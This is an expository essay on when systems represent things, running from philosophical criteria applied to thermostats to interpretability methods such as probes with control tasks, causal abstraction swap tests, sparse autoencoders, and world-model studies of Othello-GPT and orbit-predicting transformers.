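In 2020 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that we should also look at how a system uses its states. Pulling the trigger of a flintlock pistol produces a spark, which ignites the powder. The spark has a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to say that it tells the powder that someone has pulled the trigger, since the powder is passive. Ants that rush towards the source of an alarm chemical seem different, because they can also run and turn for many other reasons.

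It is hard to say exactly what makes a consumer active. Butlin considers requiring that it be able to respond to the same state in more than one way, but this is not enough. Some trees fold their leaves at night in response to a chemical. If a second chemical blocked the first, the trees would have two possible responses but would be no more active. It is also not enough that the consumer can produce the same behaviour in response to something else. If another hormone acted on the kidneys just as vasopressin does, the kidneys would be as passive as before.

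Butlin prefers to require that the smallest mechanism whose function is to respond to the state be separate from the smallest mechanism that generates the behaviour, meaning that neither is part of the other. In an ant, whatever detects the alarm chemical is plausibly separate from the motor system that moves its legs. We can then explain how the ant runs without mentioning the alarm, and separately explain how it comes to run at the right time. Representations belong in the second explanation, because their function is to coordinate behaviour with the conditions that make it appropriate. Butlin thinks the two explanations are the same for the kidneys.

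An ordinary thermostat appears to meet this condition. The smallest mechanism that responds to the coil's bend is the electrical contact, the smallest one that heats the house is the furnace, and neither is part of the other. A technician can take the thermostat off the wall and start the furnace by joining two wires. We mention the coil to explain how the furnace produces heat at the right times, which is a separate question from how it produces heat.

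One could avoid this result by saying that the behaviour is closing the circuit, since the contact both responds to the bend and closes the circuit. But Butlin also has to choose what counts as the behaviour in the case of the human brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, can represent how rewarding an outcome would be. This activity plausibly meets the condition if the behaviour is what the person does, but perhaps not if it is the next step in the brain's calculation. Butlin leans towards what the person does, which corresponds to heating the house in the thermostat's case.

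Butlin tentatively offers the condition as sufficient for representing, not as necessary. So a thermostat that fails it could still represent, and if the thermostat meets it, the condition supports the liberal view. A critic of that view could require a more active consumer that can do a wider range of other things. But this stricter requirement would also come in degrees, since an ant can do more than a furnace and a person can do more than an ant.

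### Lines around representation and lines around minds

The proposals give different verdicts on the devices.

| Proposal | Ordinary thermostat | Humidity-correcting sensor | Schedule-learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy, leaving aside biological function | Fails | Passes | Passes if several different signals can each show that people are up |
| Response to nonnomic properties | Fails | Fails | Shows two of Fodor's three signs |
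| Recruitment by learning | Fails | Fails | Passes for the motion signal but not for the temperature reading |
| Separate mechanisms for responding and behaving | Apparently passes | Apparently passes, if it controls a furnace | Apparently passes |

Part of the disagreement arises because the thresholds serve different purposes. Burge and Schulte are explaining perception. Fodor's criterion distinguishes organisms that have *mental* representations from those that don't, rather than classifying individual states. He can therefore say that a person's state represents the brightness of a lamp, although brightness is nomic, because that person can also recognise non-nomic properties, such as being a crumpled shirt. Someone could agree that a thermostat perceives nothing and has no mind, and still hold that its coil represents the temperature, just as a paper map represents a place without perceiving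 anything.

Burge denies that simple sensing is representation of any kind. Constancy alone doesn't establish this, because even if perception requires constancy, there could still be representations that aren't perceptions. To rule those out, he also needs his claim that ascribing accuracy conditions to simple sensory states explains nothing.

A smooth scale can contain a sharp line, as the series of springs did, but some lines are largely stipulated, such as a voting age of 18, since nobody's judgement changes suddenly on their birthday. A threshold for representation would be more than a stipulation if a new kind of explanation became useful at that point, or if several abilities tended to appear together there.

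The crossover in the humidity-correcting sensor and Butlin's separation between producing a behaviour and timing it are both modest examples of a change in explanation. But they mark different thresholds, because an ordinary thermostat has the separation without the crossover. The devices also show that constancy and learning can occur separately, but not how often they do in nature. A moving animal has to distinguish changes in its surroundings from changes caused by its own movement, and it may also benefit from learning where food is and from choosing among many actions. If biologists found that constancy, learning and flexible action nearly always evolved together, there would be a good case for a natural boundary around perceivers or minds, though simpler systems outside it might still represent.

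## Neural networks in which almost anything can be found

Anyone who says that a thermostat's coil represents the temperature can point to the coil and to the switch that responds to it. A language model has hundreds or thousands of numbers in each layer, and researchers have to search them for a state that might represent something. They usually search with another model, which they train until the search succeeds. With a powerful enough tool they can find almost anything, so liberal criteria cause the same problem in networks as elsewhere. But in networks, researchers can measure the problem by searching where there is nothing to find and counting how often they appear to succeed.

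### How a probe learns its task

The first layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each later layer computes a new list from the one before. A probe takes the activations of one layer and predicts some property of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. One property they tried to predict was the word's part of speech, which their data labeled with one of 45 tags.

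To train such a probe, researchers run sentences with known tags through the network, nearly 40,000 of them in this case, and store the activations for every word. The network itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives each tag k a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant:

score of tag k = aₖ · h + bₖ.

The probe chooses the tag with the highest score, and training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce its mistakes. The researchers then test it on other sentences. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly.

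A probe's success at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's activations doesn't by itself show that ELMo represents them, because the probe has also learned from the tags. If the activations preserve which word is which, a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" an article. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations lose no information about the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task. Similarly, training a large model to recognise faces from the pixels of a photograph wouldn't show that the camera represents faces. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

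### Random tags

To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45. If "dog" happened to get the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

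selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have memorised most of the answers.

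Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. They also tested an untrained network that combined ELMo's basic word vectors using random weights. A linear probe on this network still reached 96.3 per cent, so high accuracy required almost nothing that ELMo had learned about how words combine.

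Control tasks detect a probe's ability to memorise, but not its ability to work out grammar for itself. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. A probe that was poor at memorising but good at working out grammar could therefore look selective.

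Selectivity can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains the tags by prompting the language model. The method got 74.5 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective of those compared. Another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone.

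One refinement measures the probe's effort as well as its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts how many bits it takes to describe the tags to someone who already has the activations. Memorised tags take many bits to describe. If the 45 tags were equally common, a random tag would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, so a list for 10,000 words would take about 55,000 bits. A simple rule covering the same words would take far fewer. With this method, researchers don't have to adjust the probe until its selectivity is high. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, presents them as a baseline for probes.

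### Swapping one step of a computation

Even an ideal probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effects. The most developed method of this kind is causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs, such as two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ whether the faces match, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

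In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units handle the faces. Write a smile as 0 and a frown as 1, and call the faces x₃ and x₄. One unit computes x₃ − x₄ and the other x₄ − x₃, and both replace negative results with 0. If the faces match, both units are at 0. If they differ, one is at 0 and the other at 1. We can test whether this pair of units plays the role of B₂ as follows:

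1. Run the network on two squares and two smiles. The face units are at 0 and 0, and the answer is yes.
2. Run it on two squares, a smile and a frown. The face units are now at 0 and 1. Record these values.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the values of the face units with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its answer with the algorithm's prediction. In the algorithm, B₁ still says that the shapes match, but B₂ now says that the faces differ, so the answer should be no.

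The network does output "no". Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This figure is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own units. A network might store one variable in the sum of two activations and another in their difference. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back into activations. They usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train one to make the network's output after a swap match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation of the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm in a network that had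 learned the matching puzzle. But an alignment map, like a probe, is trained on the right answers, so it too might perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

### A map that runs the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

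- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the problem arises because different inputs produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and write it into some of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map can translate the coordinates back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then runs the algorithm, while the network only supplies the input and delivers the output.

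The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released versions from every stage of training, including the random starting point. The task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. A randomly initialised model has had no training, so it fails the task. Swap accuracy for this model was still 100 per cent with a powerful enough non-linear map.

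The sentences used for these swaps were not in the map's training data, so the map had not just memorised whole sentences. But it failed when the test sentences contained only new names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it, and the researchers could not fit every algorithm in practice. In the matching puzzle, their swap accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent for an odd algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step.

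Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementing an algorithm. They argue that a researcher with the right map can control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms, changing one variable while leaving the others alone. If causes are understood through manipulation, it is hard to say what more implementation could require. One could insist on "natural" mappings, or on a separate theory of what the network's states represent, but one would need a reason other than control. They compare the theorem with Conant and Ashby's, which also guarantees that some mapping exists without restricting it. But they think a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little.

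Given this reply, the theorem is less worrying for claims about algorithms than for claims about representations. According to Geiger and colleagues, an intermediate state often has its content because of its role in the algorithm. If one network implements dozens of algorithms, its states may have dozens of contents. The kind of control the theorem guarantees is also weak evidence about the network, because being able to make a network behave as an algorithm would doesn't show that the algorithm was already in it.

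### Linear maps that join unrelated features

A partial remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and combine activations but can't look up answers in a list. In the Pythia experiments, a linear map came close to perfect swap accuracy only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly tracked how well the model itself did the task. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can be misleading too.

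They begin with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". Imagine adding a neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. Let g be this neuron's activation and n the quantity that controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Suppose a linear map replaces g and n with their sum and difference, and we swap only the sum.

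| Sentence | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| The man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The model never connects gender with the verb, but the swap still changes the verb as if the model followed the rule that women take plural verbs. This happens because the map links a quantity that distinguishes the inputs to a separate one that steers the output. The 2026 paper proves that a linear map can do this whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation can do it too.

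Similar features can look more plausible than the rule about women and plural verbs. Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis is that it carries the one as schoolchildren do. If so, replacing its representation of the carry in 27 + 64 with its representation of no carry in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers made such swaps work using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They then moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions that the map had found. One direction distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along another direction, at right angles to the first. The map had again joined two separate quantities. When the researchers deleted both dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting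 two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use this feature to add, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

There may be too many explanations that fit a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning any part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. On their own, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

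One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Later units may rule out one of these readings, but often several remain possible.

Swap tests did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of fitting one or the other to the network with perfect swap accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in causal abstraction generally, agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention need not determine where the network represents each variable.

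As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations for each gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can count all the circuits in a language model. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

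Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not mind having many explanations, if they all work. The number matters more if each explanation is supposed to reveal what the network represents, since the same unit can't simply mean both "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on". Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more unit.

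### Readable features in random networks

Researchers using probes and swap tests start with a property or an algorithm in mind. They can also search for features without specifying them first, by training a sparse autoencoder, which learns many directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. To check, they have a language model describe the texts in which a direction is active, then measure how well the description predicts where else it is active.

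Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored features from Pythia models and from copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained ones'. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so the measure can detect failure.

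Random networks probably score well because the text itself has structure. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector each time a given word occurs, so some direction may be active mainly for "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" would describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. They claim only that average scores can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more in the trained ones.

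*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the tool instead of the network, by keeping key parts of some autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.72, when researchers used their features to edit what the model knew. The study also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

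Comparisons between networks need similar checks. Some researchers have argued that large models trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way, because their activations have similar structures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a reply by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that chance similarities become more common as models grow. When they controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

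### Reasons for restricting the mapping

Newman's cups had the same structure as any three cities because nobody had specified which relation among the cups counted. Requiring that the structure be used seemed to solve that problem, since a thermostat's wiring determines which differences in the coil's bend matter. Swap tests are meant to test for use, but they also become trivial when the map is unrestricted. A thermostat's switch responds to the coil without anyone's help, whereas in a swap test the researcher's map determines which activations the network receives, and may put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers therefore have to restrict the map again, and they need a reason for each restriction.

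One good reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer of a typical network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, so the next layer could pick out in a single step any property that a linear map can. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists likewise regard information as more usable when a linear readout can extract it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the linear maps may stretch the activations. But a network may use information in forms that linear maps would miss. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, and that stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

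Instead of setting a fixed limit on how complicated a map can be, one could ask how complicated it has to be. In the largest Pythia model that the 2025 study tested, an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect swap accuracy even before training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. So training apparently made the algorithm easier to find. The complexity required comes in degrees, but we have no rule for deciding how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth, and the debate about probes never produced one either.

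Geiger and colleagues suggest choosing a mapping by how well it helps us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we should expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too. They cite researchers who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then better predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. A mapping that fails as soon as the names change does not help us make such predictions.

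Predicting the results of more swaps isn't enough for this purpose. The supposed rule about women and plural verbs predicts swaps well even on new sentences, but it also implies that the model will write "the woman are" when nobody interferes, and the model doesn't. The carrying feature in Llama predicts the right sums, so the researchers couldn't rule it out from the model's ordinary answers. They had to examine the dimensions it used and then delete them. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. It may also vary with the purpose, since the carrying feature could be useful to an engineer who only wants to change a model's answers, but not to someone who wants to know when the model will add wrongly.

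## Partial claims about what a network represents

Even with a good probe and a restricted mapping, researchers seldom find that a network tracks a property perfectly. A probe may be right 85 per cent of the time, or a swap may have the predicted effect in two cases out of three. Researchers who sum up such results by saying that the network partly represents the property can mean several things.

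### What "partly" can mean

Suppose researchers probe a language model for the locations of cities. They might say that it partly represents the locations for any of these reasons:

- The activations distinguish continents but not countries.
- The probe finds a position for every city, but is usually several hundred kilometres off.
- The positions are accurate for cities in Europe and no better than guesses for cities in Africa.
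- The probe finds the locations in the middle layers but not in the first or last ones.
- The locations are easy to recover, but changing them hardly affects what the model writes about distances and directions.

Some representations described as partial are complete representations of something smaller. Activations that reliably distinguish continents fully represent which continent a city is in. A model that is accurate only for Europe represents the locations of European cities. A representation of location that appears only in the middle layers can also be complete, because it doesn't have to be present in every layer. In these cases we can drop the word "partly" and say what the model represents and where.

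Inaccuracy and lack of use are harder to rephrase. How bad an error is depends on the task. An error of several hundred kilometres is too large for finding a restaurant but may be tolerable for estimating the length of a flight. If changing the locations has only a small effect, the model may use them rarely, or use them all the time but give them little weight.

People also say "partly" when they are unsure. If one probe finds the locations and another doesn't, "the model partly represents them" may just mean the evidence is mixed.

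### Which standards allow degrees

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

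To test for information, researchers train a probe and check whether its average error is below some threshold. To test for use, they remove the information from the activations, disturbing everything else as little as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses the fact that "man" is singular, removing this information should bring the two probabilities closer to 50 per cent each. If the model instead switched to "was", that change would not show that it had been using the noun's number.

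The test for misrepresentation works in the other direction, by correcting the activations and checking whether the model's output improves. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The test also distinguishes misrepresenting from not representing, because a model can misrepresent "waltzes" only if its activations generally carry information about which words are nouns.

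All three tests produce numbers, which a researcher can turn into a yes or a no by setting thresholds. Harding says that support for a representational claim comes in degrees, because real experiments only approximate the ideal ones. This makes the evidence a matter of degree, but not the representation itself. Similarly, a detective can have stronger or weaker evidence that a suspect was in a room, even though the suspect was either there or not.

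*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Any mutual information above zero meets the first condition, so it has a minimum standard, like the adjective "wet". Robustness comes in degrees, and Yetman doubts that any cutoff would suit every case.

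Yetman objects that Harding ties each verdict to a single task. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This is a good reason not to define a representation by one task. But it is still worth recording which tasks researchers have tested, because a state that helps with one task in twenty has less reach than one that helps with all twenty.

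Yetman also leaves out the requirement of misrepresentation. A map that showed Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly would be as good as a perfect map for a driver who used only highways. And someone who consistently misread an accurate map would consistently get lost. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. However, Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the highway map meets that requirement because it misrepresents the side streets.

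Degrees have a more central place in the account that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give of beliefs in language models. They look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state treats paraphrases alike, and doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
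- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet these requirements to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as like a belief. They also show why a high score on one requirement isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had probably found some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences, so it would be misleading to say that they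 had found half a representation of truth.

These requirements apply to beliefs, and a representation of something else may not need all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity also depends partly on how researchers read the network. A state that looks scattered today may look uniform with a better method.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known test case is a network that learned to play legal moves in Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. One player has black discs and the other white. A player must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous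 move.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on millions of lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3". They never gave it the rules or a board. According to Yetman, its moves were legal up to 99.99 per cent of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of all possible games. On ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal.

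*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with an analogy. A bird calls out legal moves while you play Othello, and where it has been sitting you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the bird keeps track of the game. The evidence would be stronger if you swapped one seed for the other kind and the bird's next call fit the altered grid.

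Li and colleagues' non-linear probes identified squares as black, white or empty with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). When they edited the activations to change the board that the probe found, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. But linear probes managed only 76 to 79 per cent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the worry that the non-linear probe may have worked out the board by itself.

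At that point, one might have said that the network represented the board only partly in a form that its next layer could easily use. Nanda and colleagues showed later in 2023 that the researchers had been looking for the wrong property. The network keeps track of whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

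colour = m × t.

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them together, so it can't compute the colour from m and t. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to find "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colour, accuracy rose. They could also change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single direction to the activations, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku represents the groups of cells to which the game's constraints apply, rather than each cell separately, as a network trained on Othello does. A researcher who looked only for single cells could mistake a good representation of the groups for a poor representation of the cells.

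Even a high probe score needs a baseline, because many discs in Othello never change colour, and a list of who played where already gets much of the board right. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes' accuracy with that of a board whose discs are never flipped. It concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest when the probe classifies discs as "mine" or "yours".

Accuracy per square also differs from accuracy per board. If a probe were right about each of the 64 squares 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only

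0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent of the time. "The network represents nearly every square" and "the network usually represents the whole board" are therefore very different claims.

So Othello-GPT scores high on information. It also scores high on use, since changing the internal board changes the predicted moves in the right way. But it doesn't use the board equally throughout a game. Yetman reports that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

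### One board or many local rules

Later researchers asked whether Othello-GPT has a unified model of the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 analysis that concluded the network relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model. Such a heuristic might mark a square as flipped whenever a few nearby squares show a certain pattern. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise looks for single neurons that follow simple rules, but describes the network as first updating its board and then using the board to find legal moves.

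The two descriptions are compatible. People can multiply using a memorised table or a general method and get the same answer. Similarly, hundreds of local rules could together produce an accurate representation of the board, which later layers then use. The local rules matter because each may fail in unusual positions, so a network that relies on them may represent the current state of the board without representing the rules of Othello in general.

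There is good evidence that the board representation is shared across many uses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, found similar board features in all of them, and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board's layout without supervision. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that learned Othello along with variants of its rules. These networks had one board representation for both games, and edits based on a probe for one game also worked in the other. When a sequence of moves could belong to either of two games, the network represented both boards and gave one more weight once the rules conflicted. With another variant, the network settled on the classic game early, and its representation of the alternative board deteriorated.

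Vafa and colleagues tested how much a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample of these labels, and examined the labels they predicted for other move sequences. One score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board. The other measures how well it distinguishes sequences that lead to different boards. A perfect score on either measure is 1. Both are needed because a network that always answered 0 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing any boards.

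| Type of network | Consistency, untrained | Consistency, trained on Othello | Distinguishing boards, untrained | Distinguishing boards, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |

After learning Othello, the transformer, which is the type of network Othello-GPT is, was no more consistent and was worse at distinguishing boards. The other two networks became much more consistent but also distinguished fewer boards. Vafa and colleagues found that this was because the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed exactly the same legal moves. When they trained a network to predict the whole board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

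Here "partly" means that the network preserves differences between boards better when those differences affect the next move, but doesn't entirely lose the others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) investigates why Othello networks encode squares that have no bearing on the next move. A square may matter several moves later, so it helps to encode it early, and the same circuits may handle both squares that affect the next move and squares that don't.

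Othello-GPT gets a middling score on the relations it preserves, based on these results. To predict legal moves after an edit, its later layers must combine information about squares that lie in a line, so the network uses some relations among squares. The directions in its activations don't have to be arranged like the board for this, just as Kosslyn's row of cells didn't have to look like a square. But relations between whole boards, such as which boards are the same, only weakly guide new learning.

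How far the network generalizes beyond its training data depends on which games count as outside that data. It did very well on games from the missing quarter of the tree. *How High Is 0.6?* found that its predicted moves were legal 99.94 per cent of the time overall, but 98.67 per cent after a player had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't show. Such figures don't establish that a network is reliable on every possible game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks trained on chess games. Those with less training data predicted legal moves about 95 to 97 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. But when adversaries chose moves to lead the networks into errors, at least one adversary succeeded nearly every time against most of the networks.

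Another 2026 project, *Chess-World-Model*, addresses the same problem with a benchmark of ten million games. A network has to reconstruct the exact position from a list of legal moves, including facts that a picture of the board wouldn't show. *Chess-World-Model* notes that games between people cover only a small part of legal play, so a network can do well on them by using familiar patterns.

### Good predictions without the law of gravity

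Othello-GPT at least has an internal board that it uses, but Vafa and colleagues also studied a network that made excellent predictions and showed little sign of the structure they were looking for. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

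The positions followed Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had this law inside it, it should have been easy to train it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as training data, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, three of which didn't mention distance at all. When they repeated the test with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

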